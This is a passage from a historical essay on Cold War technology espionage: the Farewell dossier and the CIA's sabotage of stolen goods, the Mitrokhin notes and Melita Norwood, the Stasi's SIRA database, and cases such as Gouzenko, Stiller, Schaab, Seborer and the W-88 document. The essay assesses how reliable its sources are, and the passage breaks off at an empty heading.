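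The American government published some of what it knew in two reports. The first, which the CIA published in April 1982, described "vast amounts" of militarily significant technology reaching the Soviet Union and its allies, but gave few numbers. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reprinted its text for Congress. The second, which the Pentagon released in September 1985, included the statistics. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that a recipient might find the second report's "graphics and style familiar", which suggests that the CIA had prepared it too.

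According to the 1985 report, collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980 and obtained over 400,000 technical documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment. Soviet engineers used about a fifth of the documents and half of the equipment to improve weapons and other military hardware. Intelligence services, including those of Eastern Europe, were involved in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that Moscow considered most significant.

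By the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western technology, mostly in modest ways. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that this technology had raised the technical level of 66 percent of the projects, shortened or eliminated research stages in 27 percent, led to new projects in 5 percent of cases, and changed the direction of the other 2 percent.

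Not all of this was theft. The Pentagon judged that about three-quarters of the most significant items had probably been under some form of government control, so the other quarter may have been freely available. A French official who studied Vetrov's papers noted that Soviet spies got much of their information from open sources. The 1985 figures also don't independently confirm Vetrov's documents, because many of the figures probably came from those documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, traces the figure of 5,000 projects to his papers.

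The documents did not settle the argument in Washington either. *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, a 1982 press report, found broad agreement that the Soviet effort was massive, but continuing debate about the damage. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who read the files as a White House intelligence official, recalled that the FBI thought people were overstating the losses. The CIA feared that if the United States expelled Soviet scientists and diplomats, its own officers would lose access in Moscow.

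### Arrests and expulsions

Vetrov did not know the agents' names, so investigators had to work back from what the agents had stolen. Many of the files were technical reports that still showed when and where they originated. An investigator could go to the company or laboratory a report came from and ask who had access to it. Venona's analysts, by contrast, usually had to start with a cover name and a few personal details.

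Oleson names two agents whose careers ended because of the dossier. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, worked for the KGB from 1973 to 1983 and supplied information on the European Ariane rocket. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, delivered specifications of the Tornado fighter. Oleson took both cases from an unpublished 1999 paper by David Major, a former FBI official, so the dates are second-hand. If the dates are right, Bourdiol had been spying for about eight years when Vetrov handed over his first documents, and he continued for about two more. Oleson does not explain this delay. The DST may have needed the time to find him, or it may have waited to protect Vetrov.

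CIA director William Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn allied governments about Line X. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Other countries expelled about 150 Line X officers over the following year, by Major's count, and the KGB withdrew another 200 before anyone could arrest or expel them. Weiss's total of about 200 officers and sources expelled or compromised is close to the sum of France's 47 and Major's 150.

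Weiss believed that this permanently destroyed the core of Soviet technology collection, but the 1985 Pentagon report casts doubt on that. Two years after the French expulsions, it still forecast that Soviet collectors would satisfy more than 5,000 requests in the five years to 1985, compared with 3,500 in the previous five. The forecast may have relied on older documents, and it covered every collector worldwide, while Weiss was writing mainly about Europe. Still, it suggests that the expulsions damaged one part of a system that had other ways to obtain technology.

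In December 1983 the head of the DST's Soviet section published an article on what the service had learned, and *Le Monde* reported the operation itself in 1985. By then Mitterrand suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share what it received.

### Altered goods

Vetrov's documents came from files still in use. They included requests that Line X had not yet filled, so the CIA knew what the Soviets would accept if someone offered it. Older records, such as the notes on KGB files that the archivist Vasili Mitrokhin handed to Britain in 1992, usually cannot help the victim in this way.

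Weiss recalled proposing to Casey in January 1982 that the CIA fill open requests with its own products, designed to look genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if Moscow discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan approved it. The FBI handled the American side and the CIA handled operations abroad, with help from American companies.

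According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Oleson repeats a claim that the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. Technicians had modified the machine so that it would work properly only for the first few months.

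The programme's existence is reasonably well supported. Weiss noted that *Aviation Week* had reported it, and the 2012 conference, whose main speaker was Reagan's former national security adviser Richard Allen, treated it as fact. Casey had also told the Senate in October 1981 that he was developing an "offensive counterintelligence program" against foreign collection of American technology. But his statement makes Weiss's account of how the programme started look incomplete, since some kind of operation was under way three months before Weiss's meeting.

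Its results are much less certain. Most claims about the sabotage come from Weiss, and several apparently separate accounts lead back to him. The columnist William Safire, who wrote about the operation in 2004, had worked with Weiss. Weiss claimed that the Soviets never detected the programme, but Thomas Reed, who had worked with him on Reagan's National Security Council staff, said the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing faulty technology.

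### The pipeline explosion

Reed is also the source of the programme's most famous story. Weiss had written only that flawed turbines were installed on a Soviet gas pipeline. In Reed's version, which Oleson retells, Line X tried to steal pipeline control software from a Canadian company. The CIA, forewarned by Vetrov, hid instructions in the software before it reached the Soviet Union. The software ran normally for four or five months, then changed pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure burst the welds. American satellites supposedly detected the explosion in Siberia, which an Air Force intelligence chief estimated at three kilotons, and Weiss told his worried colleagues that there was nothing to fear.

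The political scientist Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 that confirmed the explosion, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. The US government has released nothing to confirm it, and a former KGB official has denied it. Different accounts date it anywhere from April to late October 1982.

The earlier dates also conflict with Weiss's account. If he proposed the deception in January 1982, programmers still had to alter the software, and Soviet engineers had to install it and run it for at least four months before the explosion. An explosion in April would have been impossible, and one in June very unlikely. October is possible, but no independent evidence supports it. The explosion is therefore not an established result of Vetrov's spying, and even the claim about flawed turbines depends on Weiss's account.

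### How the KGB found out

The West had lost its source by the time the first altered goods could have arrived. Vetrov stopped coming to meetings in February 1982, after wounding his mistress and killing a man in Moscow. A Soviet court sent him to prison as an ordinary criminal. The DST learned of his arrest only that autumn, from the Americans. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the killing to November 1982, perhaps because the news took so long to reach the West.

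Sources date Vetrov's execution anywhere from January 1983 to 1985. Weiss and CF2R give only the year 1983, Oleson gives January 1983, and Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing former KGB officers, gives late 1983. A French defence library's catalogue entry for Nart and Debain's *L'affaire Farewell* (2013) lists Vetrov's dates as 1932 to 1985. Raymond Nart ran the case at the DST, but a catalogue entry is weak evidence. January 1983 is the least likely date, because Vetrov's handler believed that the KGB discovered the betrayal only after the French expulsions in April 1983. Late 1983 and 1985 both remain possible.

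The date affects the explanation of how the KGB caught him. Oleson writes that Vetrov gave himself away in a careless letter to his wife from prison, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that his mistress helped the KGB identify him. The handler's chronology suggests that the expulsions exposed him. France chose the 47 officials from among those Vetrov had identified, so if the KGB executed him after April 1983, the French may have exposed their own source by using his information.

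## Archives that left with a defector or outlived the state

Vetrov copied files that his colleagues were still using, and the supply ended when he went to prison. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, spent 12 years taking notes on older files and brought them to Britain in 1992. The East German foreign intelligence service left behind a database and a card index when the country ceased to exist in 1990. These archives cover decades, but most of the thefts they record had ended long before a Western government could read about them.

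### Twelve years of notes

Mitrokhin joined the KGB's foreign intelligence arm in 1948. His postings abroad went badly, and in 1956 the service moved him to its archives. In 1972 it opened a second headquarters in the woods outside Moscow and assigned him to move and catalogue some 300,000 files. According to *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson 2025), a CIA officer's review of Gordon Corera's book of the same name, Mitrokhin made cryptic notes on the files he handled and hid them in his jacket, shoes and socks. He wrote them up at home at night and at weekends, without telling his wife or son.

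The KGB was now vulnerable in the same way as the companies it stole from, because Mitrokhin had a legitimate reason to open its files and the files stayed on the shelves. Its physical security was also worse than its reputation. Corera writes that staff at the old headquarters once found a drunken vagrant asleep on a windowsill, and nobody could work out how he had got in.

Mitrokhin retired in 1984 and typed up much of the material, mostly by country. After the Soviet Union broke up, he offered it to the Americans. The CIA turned him away several times, sometimes by a decision on the spot and sometimes on instructions from headquarters, according to Corera's account in *KGB defector turned to Britain only after US rejected him several times*. Ericson finds this almost inexplicable, because the CIA was then hunting for a KGB spy in its own ranks, who turned out to be Aldrich Ames. The notes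 would probably not have exposed Ames, who began spying the year after Mitrokhin retired, but they would have helped with other American cases.

On 24 March 1992 Mitrokhin walked into a British embassy in one of the Baltic capitals. Britain's official account does not name the city, but SpyTalk's *the kgb clerk who kept the receipts*, an article on Corera's book, puts the embassy in Vilnius and quotes a description of him as "grubby" and "unshaven". The British took him seriously and asked him to come back, although a pensioner with home-typed pages and no original documents was easy to mistake for a crank. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), a parliamentary inquiry into how Britain handled the material, he returned on 9 April with more than 2,000 closely typed pages. He brought more in June, and that autumn MI6, Britain's foreign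 intelligence service, moved him and his family to Britain.

### What the notes yielded

The American volume alone ran to 800 typed pages. There were also 27 envelopes and 107 exercise books of handwritten notes, and one envelope held details of 645 KGB agents and contacts. MI6 gave the British material to MI5 at once and sent the American and Canadian material to those countries in July 1992. It took about six years to translate everything. The British government told the Intelligence and Security Committee in its reply that the notes had led to over 3,500 counter-intelligence reports for 36 countries. The notes contained more than 200 leads in Britain.

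These totals cover everything the KGB did abroad, including subversion and planned sabotage, so they do not show how many reports concerned stolen technology. The number of British leads also overstates how useful many of them were. MI5 sorted its cases into four categories by likely damage and put most of the new ones in the lowest two. Many other entries concerned people who were dead or whom the courts had already dealt with.

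Engelsberg Ideas' *How Mitrokhin waged war from the archives*, another review of Corera's book, says Mitrokhin's leads still almost overwhelmed British and American intelligence. The FBI opened or revived several investigations because of them, including one into Robert Lipka, a former NSA employee whom it arrested in 1996.

### What notes without originals can prove

Mitrokhin brought only his own notes on KGB documents, not the documents themselves. Readers who rely on an entry therefore have to trust the KGB officer who wrote the original file, and who may have exaggerated an agent's value to impress Moscow. They also have to trust Mitrokhin, who chose what to copy and could make mistakes. Vetrov's papers and the Venona telegrams had only the first problem.

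To test Mitrokhin's notes, MI5 compared the British volume with espionage cases in its own records, and MI6 accepted him as genuine mainly on this basis. The comparison supports the collection as a whole, but it cannot confirm an individual entry about a case MI5 had not known about. The Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)*, a guide to the typescripts now in Cambridge, warns that the college cannot establish whether the information is true. Outside historians cannot check the typescripts against his handwritten notes, which remain classified.

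An entry in Mitrokhin's notes is most useful as a lead. Investigators can learn from it that the KGB had an agent with a certain cover name, and it can contain enough detail to find him. MI5 identified an agent called HUNT even though the notes gave a distorted version of his real name. He was a junior civil servant who had worked on unclassified matters, and he had died by the time MI5 identified him. Mitrokhin could help investigators read his notes, but he often had nothing to add because he had not worked on the cases himself.

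The absence of a name from Mitrokhin's notes proves very little, because he copied only part of the archive and stopped in 1984. Some of his notes concerned Michael John Smith, whom a British court convicted in 1993 of breaking the Official Secrets Act, but they cannot have documented those offences, which Smith committed between 1990 and 1992.

The notes were close to useless in court. MI5's legal adviser thought British judges would very probably refuse to admit them. Prosecutors would need a confession or some other evidence, as they had with Fuchs.

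### Melita Norwood

Norwood was secretary to the chairman of the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, which did secret research for Britain's atomic programme. MI5 first took an interest in her in 1933. When officials vetted her for access to secrets in 1945, MI5 raised doubts about her communist associations. Neither MI5 nor the police could substantiate them, and she received her clearance. Her access ended in 1949, when the association's secret contract ran out. The government withdrew her clearance in 1951, after new concerns, and refused her another in 1962.

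Up to this point the concerns about Norwood were about her politics, as they had been with Fuchs before Venona. In 1965 MI5 received information about spying that had taken place just after the war, and it began a long investigation. It concluded in 1966 that Norwood was TINA, an agent in the Venona messages, and had spied in the 1940s. It told the Home Secretary of its suspicions but had no evidence it could use in court. It chose not to question her because doing so would have revealed knowledge that mattered to other investigations. According to Mitrokhin's notes, she recruited HUNT for the KGB in 1967.

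The notes reached MI5's spy investigators in June 1992. They described an agent with the cover name HOLA and confirmed that she was Norwood. MI5 had identified her 26 years before it read the notes, though the press treated her as a newly discovered atomic spy in 1999. The notes gave MI5 a second source, independent of the decrypted messages, and some further details, such as the recruitment of HUNT.

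MI5 again decided not to question Norwood. Until well into 1993 it had to protect Mitrokhin and the leads to spies who might still be active, and an interview could have alerted them. When that risk had fallen, the officer on the case consulted MI5's legal adviser. He saw little prospect of a prosecution because Norwood was still a committed communist and unlikely to confess, she was very old, and the spying had taken place almost 50 years earlier. He also worried that people would accuse MI5 of harassing an old lady.

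MI5 should have put the question to the Law Officers, the ministers who advise the government on prosecutions, but did not. The case then "slipped out of sight" from November 1993 to August 1998, while staff were busy with other leads from Mitrokhin and East German records, and with new work against Irish terrorism. The Intelligence and Security Committee accepted little of this as an excuse. It said MI5 had made serious failures in not consulting the Law Officers and not keeping the case under review, and it believed that MI5 had in effect prevented a prosecution.

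The Norwood case resurfaced because of the publication of Mitrokhin's material, which he had made a condition of his cooperation with Britain. The government chose the historian Christopher Andrew to write a book with him. In March 1999 MI5 finally asked the Attorney General whether it was still possible to prosecute Norwood. He replied that the last opportunity had been in 1992. A court would have stopped the case as an abuse of process, since the authorities had known about her for years and done nothing.

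The officials overseeing Mitrokhin's book planned to leave out Norwood's name. David Rose, a journalist making a BBC series, worked it out from another book on Soviet espionage and his own research in Washington, then found her in the London telephone directory. He also had most of the text of Mitrokhin's book, which MI6 had arranged for the BBC to see. On 10 August Norwood admitted to him that she was HOLA. *The Times* published her name on 11 September 1999.

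She had access to the secret work from 1945 to 1949, so the government learned of the theft 16 to 20 years after it happened, through the Venona codebreakers and MI5's investigation. Mitrokhin's notes led only to the public disclosure, at least half a century after the theft, and they did so only because he insisted on a book.

### A few weeks at most

The KGB regarded Norwood as an important agent, but MI5 gave the committee a much lower estimate of the harm she had done.

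Most of the association's secret research concerned cladding, the metal sleeve around the uranium fuel in a reactor. The sleeve must protect the uranium from corrosion, keep radioactive products out of the cooling water and let heat through, without absorbing too many of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Britain had no access to American reactor designs and developed its own sleeve. The first Soviet reactor was a copy of the American one and used similar aluminium sleeves. The US government had partly described the American sleeves in an official report in 1945, and the Soviets had spies in the American programme. British work on a different design might have helped the Soviets with particular problems, but MI5 judged that it would have saved them "at most" a few weeks.

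MI5 had a reason to play the damage down, since the committee was examining why it had let her go. Its argument is still persuasive because it depends on differences between the two reactor designs, which other experts can check. A more important limit is that MI5 estimated what someone in her position could have passed on, without a list of what she actually delivered. The estimate also covers only the bomb programme. She kept spying after 1949, when the association no longer did secret government work, and MI5 did not estimate the value of any industrial research she may have copied then.

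Investigators identified Fuchs within eight years, and MI5 ranked him and Theodore Hall as the most damaging atomic spies because they supplied what amounted to a blueprint for the first American plutonium bomb. The time it took to identify each spy depended on which messages the codebreakers could read and when. The further delay before Norwood's name came out was mostly MI5's choice. These delays had little to do with the value of the stolen material, so a late discovery is not evidence of a large loss.

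### The East German database and card index

Mitrokhin chose what to copy, so his archive reflects what he thought important. The East German records are closer to a complete register because the service that carried out the thefts compiled them for its own use.

The HVA was the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. After the Berlin Wall fell, the HVA got permission to dissolve itself, and in the first half of 1990 its officers destroyed most of their files. They missed some magnetic tapes with copies of SIRA, the database in which the HVA registered incoming information. Specialists at the German agency responsible for the Stasi's records made the tapes readable in 1998.

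SIRA is a catalogue, and most of the documents it lists are gone. Each entry gives the date the HVA received an item and keywords describing its content. It identifies the source only by a registration number and cover name, according to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, BSE Focus' summary of research on the database. A company that recognised one of its designs in the keywords could therefore learn when the HVA received it but not who had taken it.

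The names were in the HVA's card index. The CIA obtained a microfilm copy, known as the Rosenholz files, around the time East Germany collapsed. How the CIA got it is still disputed. One set of cards linked real names to registration numbers, and another linked registration numbers to cover names. In 1993 the CIA let German officials read the material in the United States and take notes, and between 2000 and 2003 the American government gave Germany copies.

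SIRA and the card index are much more useful together. If a SIRA entry shows that the HVA received drawings of a machine tool in May 1983 from a source with a certain registration number, an investigator can look up that number in the card index and find a name. The investigator still has to check the name, because the HVA also made cards for people it was only interested in, and several people could share a registration number. A card without a matching record of deliveries is weak evidence that someone spied.

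German investigators thus had access to names about five years before they could read the catalogue of what the HVA had received. In the Fuchs case, by contrast, codebreakers knew about the theft before anyone could name the thief. West Germany had learned of some East German thefts much earlier, for instance from Werner Stiller, an HVA officer who defected in 1979. But a 1970 theft documented only in SIRA stayed hidden for 28 years, and by then East Germany no longer existed.

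### What the stolen technology was worth

SIRA also let researchers measure the value of espionage without relying on estimates from the officials who ran it. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared the flow of stolen information with productivity in East German industry.

The database lists 189,725 items that the Stasi received between 1970 and 1989, an average of about 26 a day. The two economists used the keywords to work out which industries each item could help. They also compared each industry's total factor productivity, the amount it produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, in West and East Germany. They then tested whether the East German industries that received more information later closed more of the gap with their West German counterparts.

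Industrial espionage substantially raised East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's, but did not bring it close to catching up. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been 40 percent of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35 percent without the stolen information.

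Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gain. Totals such as the 400,000 documents that the Pentagon said Soviet collectors had obtained in five years may therefore be misleading, since most of the documents may have been worth very little. The gains were larger in industries that were already closer to the West German level. One likely explanation is that engineers in those industries had the skills and equipment to use what they received, while engineers further behind could not build the product even with the drawings.

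The main difficulty is separating the effect of the stolen information from other reasons an industry might improve. If East German planners ordered the most espionage for the industries they also funded most, those industries would have advanced faster anyway. Glitz and Meyersson could compare industries and years, but they could not randomly assign stolen designs to industries. Productivity is also hard to measure in a planned economy, where officials set the prices. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the exact figure of 13.3 percent.

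The estimate covers 20 years of espionage across a whole economy. A small share of the items accounted for most of the benefit, so a company cannot calculate what its own stolen design was worth to East Germany by dividing the total by the number of thefts.

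## Defectors and informants who gave single leads

Most people who betray an intelligence service know far less than Mitrokhin's notes or the East German card index contained. They may have only a cover name, an agent's old job, the date of a meeting or one document. To identify the agent, investigators list everyone who could have taken the secret and cross off those who don't fit the details. This works only if the list is complete and the details are true. Even if a single name remains, they still need a confession, an original document or a second source to confirm the theft.

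### Igor Gouzenko and Alan Nunn May

Gouzenko, the GRU code clerk who revealed that the Manhattan Project had leaked, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in September 1945 with papers about its agents. One agent, with the cover name ALEK, was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had come to Canada in 1943 to work on the atomic project. According to the Nuclear Museum, May gave the Soviets small samples of uranium-233 and uranium-235, copies of research papers, and information about reactors and the first atomic bomb test.

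Officials matched ALEK to Nunn May almost immediately. Coldspur notes that MI5's first concern was that he was about to leave Canada for London. By 29 September the Canadian prime minister was in Washington to meet President Truman, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Igor Sergeievich Gouzenko*. The bomb test was in July, so Western governments learned of Nunn May's last thefts within about two months, though the earliest could have been more than two years old by then.

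Police took another six months to arrest Nunn May. Gouzenko had also revealed the arrangements for him to meet a Soviet contact in London, which gave MI5 a chance to collect its own evidence. *May, Allan Nunn* (2010), an entry on an intelligence reference blog, describes how MI5 watched him and had an agent, Klop Ustinov, pose as the contact. Nunn May did not turn up. He confessed when the British confronted him with what they had. Police arrested him in March 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

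Nunn May's confession confirmed the theft but did not lead investigators to anyone else. The National Archives, which holds MI5's file on him, notes that he never named the others involved or explained how he had been recruited. William Skardon, who later questioned Fuchs, visited Nunn May in prison in March 1949 and learned little, according to *Mystery over UK atomic spy solved*, a news report on the MI5 files. Nunn May gave a substantive account only in a statement he dictated in his last days, according to his NZ Herald obituary.

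Gouzenko also said that a spy called ELLI had worked inside British intelligence in 1942 or 1943. Investigators could not resolve this lead as they had the one about ALEK, and researchers still disagree about who ELLI was. Gouzenko had heard about ELLI from a colleague in Moscow, whereas he had embassy papers about ALEK, who was an active agent when Gouzenko defected.

### Werner Stiller

Stiller was a physicist and a first lieutenant in the HVA's Sector for Science and Technology. His section spied on Western physics research and nuclear technology. According to Glocke's *Werner Stiller* (2002), he offered his services to the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, more than six months before he fled. He reached the BND through his girlfriend's brother and gave it his first leads on East German agents while still working for the HVA.

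In December 1978 East German postal inspectors found one of Stiller's letters to the BND, written in invisible ink. The investigation moved slowly, and he crossed into West Berlin on 18 January 1979, about a day and a half before investigators would have reached him. He brought microfilm of 20,000 sheets.

Stiller provided far more than a single lead, but prosecutors still had to build a separate case against each agent. They opened more than 100 investigations, and the authorities arrested 17 agents. The HVA withdrew at least 15 others from West Germany because it feared he had exposed them.

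A defector's flight also warns the service he has left, so a lead could be right even if the agent got away. The sector wrote a report on Stiller's escape the next day, the *Sachstandsbericht über die Ereignisse nach der Flucht Werner Stillers* (1979), which the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive, has published. The HVA could work out which agents Stiller had known about and call them home before the police arrived. While he was still in his job, the HVA had no such warning, but the BND could not arrest many people without endangering him.

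Stiller had worked full-time for the service since August 1972, so he could have known first-hand about roughly six and a half years of thefts. He also showed the West how the sector was organised. Its four main departments together had nearly 300 staff, about 100 of whom evaluated what the others collected. Glocke concludes that West Germany had underestimated East German espionage against its science and industry. The historian Kristie Macrakis told the Press Herald that Stiller's defection "shut things down for a while".

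Agents whom Stiller did not expose could remain hidden for at least another decade. In one account, given in Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science* (2009), a spy walked into the American embassy in Warsaw in 1992 and sold the CIA the HVA's list of names for $75,000.

### Hussein Kamel and Karl-Heinz Schaab

Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work from United Nations inspectors and now had to assume he would tell them about it. It handed the International Atomic Energy Agency more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

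After Kamel defected, Iraq's disclosures revealed how much Schaab, a German engineer, had helped its nuclear programme. Kamel may have known nothing about him. The case differs from Gouzenko's and Stiller's because the evidence came from the state that had bought the technology, which was trying to limit the damage from Kamel's defection.

Schaab was an expert on gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs. From 1970 to 1982 he worked at MAN, a German company that developed them. In 1989 a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, asked him to sell the Iraqis drawings of the TC-11, an experimental three-metre centrifuge designed for the European enrichment company Urenco. Stemmler had already given them many documents and thought they would pay a new seller more.

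*Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a history on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes the sale. Stemmler drove the drawings to Vienna and put them in a station locker. Schaab collected them and took them to the Iraqis at a hotel. He asked for 150,000 marks, the Iraqis offered 60,000, and the two sides settled on 100,000. The Iraqis dated the sale to August 1989, but the history accepts Schaab's date of late September or early October.

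German authorities had suspected the right people before the sale. Some MAN employees knew by September 1988 that Stemmler was helping an Arab country with centrifuges, and Schaab later said that the company reported Stemmler. In July 1989 the police picked up Stemmler and three others, questioned them all day and released them without charge. Schaab recalled that officers spent 15 minutes with him and told him any business with Iraq needed an export licence. He sold the drawings within about three months.

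In 1993 a German court convicted Schaab of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors to Iraq, which it treated as a minor offence. German authorities therefore knew who he was and that he had supplied rotors, but not that he had sold classified drawings. Following Iraq's disclosures, prosecutors reopened the case in late 1995, about six years after he sold the drawings.

It took nearly four more years to convict him. Schaab fled to Brazil in July 1996 and was jailed there that December, but Brazil's supreme court ruled in his favour in March 1998. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks dates his voluntary return to Germany to 24 September 1996. The year must be a misprint for 1998, since he was still in Brazil then and did not win his case until 1998.

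Prosecutors charged Schaab with treason in February 1999. Almost all the drawings had only the lowest security marking or none, so the prosecutors had to argue that the drawings were more secret together than individually. Schaab confessed, which helped them reconstruct what he had supplied. The court sentenced him to five years but counted each month he had spent in a Brazilian jail as three, so he went free.

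Stemmler died before Kamel defected, so the story of how the drawings left MAN comes mainly from Schaab, who benefited from presenting his dead colleague as the instigator. Iraq's files were incomplete. Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge programme and was at the Vienna meeting, told the Los Angeles Times that he had buried designs and parts in his garden after the 1991 war (*Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*).

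### Oscar Seborer

The FBI's lead to Seborer came from Jack Childs, a member of the American Communist Party who had been an FBI informant since 1952. In November 1954 Childs travelled to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. There he heard a Canadian communist ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer".

In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, the historians Klehr and Haynes (2019) reconstructed the rest from FBI files. Needleman wanted to find out through Canadian communists what had happened to the brothers Oscar and Stuart Seborer. Childs offered to help, which got Needleman to explain why he wanted to know.

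| Date | What Needleman told Childs |
|---|---|
| Early 1955 | He was looking for American friends in Moscow, the brothers of his assistant Max Seborer |
| August 1955 | The brothers had fled when "trouble started" in 1951 |
| September 1955 | Oscar had been "in New Mexico" and later at a submarine base |
| November 1955 | Oscar had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb" |

Needleman wrote the most dangerous details on paper and then burned it. An FBI microphone in his office recorded the September conversation, so the FBI did not have to rely on Childs's memory of what Needleman said, though Needleman could still have been wrong.

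Seborer's career, as shown in personnel records, matched the lead. He was an Army electrical engineer who worked at Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site in Tennessee, and then at Los Alamos from December 1944 until 1946. He later worked on sonar for the Navy. Security officers had twice reported him as a risk because of his communist connections, but had found no sign of espionage. He and Stuart sailed for Europe in July 1951.

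The FBI showed pictures of the Seborers to Harry Gold, David Greenglass and other witnesses from the Rosenberg case, but none recognised the family. The bureau could not question Seborer's friends freely, because Needleman would have heard about it and might have suspected Childs. Childs and his brother Morris were the bureau's best sources on the party's dealings with Moscow, so agents used an old letter from a worried relative as a pretext for a limited inquiry.

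The pretext worked, but the suspects were in East Germany, and later in Moscow. The investigation continued at a low level for years. When Stuart's former wife returned to the United States in 1969, the FBI interviewed her several times. She denied knowing about any espionage, and the bureau had no independent evidence to press her with.

That evidence came from notes that Alexander Vassiliev had taken from KGB files, which became public in 2009. They included a 1947 message about a group of agents organised by an intermediary at Amtorg. Three of the agents were brothers, and one, with the cover name GODSEND, had passed on information from Los Alamos. Venona's codebreakers had never read this message. The message alone was not enough to identify GODSEND, because thousands of veterans had left the bomb project and many had gone to university.

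Neither the FBI nor Vassiliev had both Seborer's name and the cover name GODSEND. Klehr and Haynes connected the two after finding a few dozen relevant pages among tens of thousands that the FBI had released in 2011. The details about the brothers, Amtorg and Los Alamos matched in both sources. Moscow had also asked whether GODSEND could return to Los Alamos, and Seborer applied for a civilian job there in May 1947. No document in either collection states that Seborer was GODSEND, but a coincidence on so many points is very unlikely.

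The FBI got its first hint roughly eight to ten years after Seborer's time at Los Alamos and a clear allegation about a year later. The public learned of him in 2019, four years after he died in Moscow. What he stole is still uncertain. Needleman spoke of the bomb's formula, but the KGB wrote in its 1947 message that the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have supplied the GRU before the KGB took over the group, but their evidence for this is circumstantial.

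*The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020) found that Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and had only a limited view of the project. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, checked the laboratory's classified records and disagreed with the *New York Times*, which had claimed after the discovery that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies there. Fuchs had helped develop the implosion bomb and knew far more. The records show what Seborer could have known, which sets a rough upper limit on what he could have passed on.

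### The W-88 document

In 1995 a walk-in outside China gave the CIA a Chinese document marked "Secret". It contained classified information about the W-88, a compact American thermonuclear warhead carried by submarine missiles. Investigators had to establish whether the man was a genuine source, whether the information was true, where it had leaked from and who had leaked it. But they treated an answer to one of these questions as if it answered the others.

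The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has explained convincingly why China would reveal that it had American secrets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* suggests that China may have made a colossal misjudgment. Others have proposed that China released the document by mistake, or that it wanted to check whether its information was right by seeing how Washington reacted.

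A planted source can still provide true information. The CIA issued a formal warning about the document in July 1996, and the FBI suspended its investigation. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, reviewed the matter and stood by its analysis. The FBI resumed work in August. The Attorney General's Review Team, which later examined the case for the Justice Department, interviewed the weapons experts who had assessed the evidence in 1995, and none of them objected to keeping the finding. They could check the document's contents against the real warhead, regardless of who had sent it.

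#### How much China had

The document dated from 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*. If that date is genuine, the leak happened at least seven years before the CIA received the evidence. Wise (1999) pointed out in *The Politics of Nuclear Espionage* that the document did not contain blueprints of the warhead.

China's progress in nuclear weapons, including tests of smaller and lighter warheads, had already led analysts at the Department of Energy to suspect a theft. This evidence was weaker, because Chinese designers faced the same physics as American ones and might have reached a similar design themselves. A group of weapons designers and intelligence analysts assembled by the department concluded that stolen information had helped China see what was achievable and avoid dead ends, but that China might have made the observed advances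 on its own.

A House committee led by Christopher Cox reached a much more alarming conclusion in its May 1999 report: China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, the committee acknowledged that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in, but noted that analysts still considered the design information American.

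Critics objected mainly to how much the committee inferred from this. Representative John Spratt, one of its members, said the committee had no evidence that China had obtained blueprints or detailed engineering specifications, according to the Arms Control Association. The association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* explains that committee staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998 and that the committee heard testimony on it at two hearings. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) called the report "a propaganda piece" and noted that another committee member, Norm Dicks, had described it as a worst-case assessment.

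The intelligence agencies' damage assessment, also from 1999, fell between these positions. The agencies judged that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of nuclear weapons by letting it concentrate on promising designs. This agrees with the weapons experts' 1995 conclusion. The evidence supports the claim that China stole useful information, but not that it had the plans for the warhead.

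#### The search for the leak

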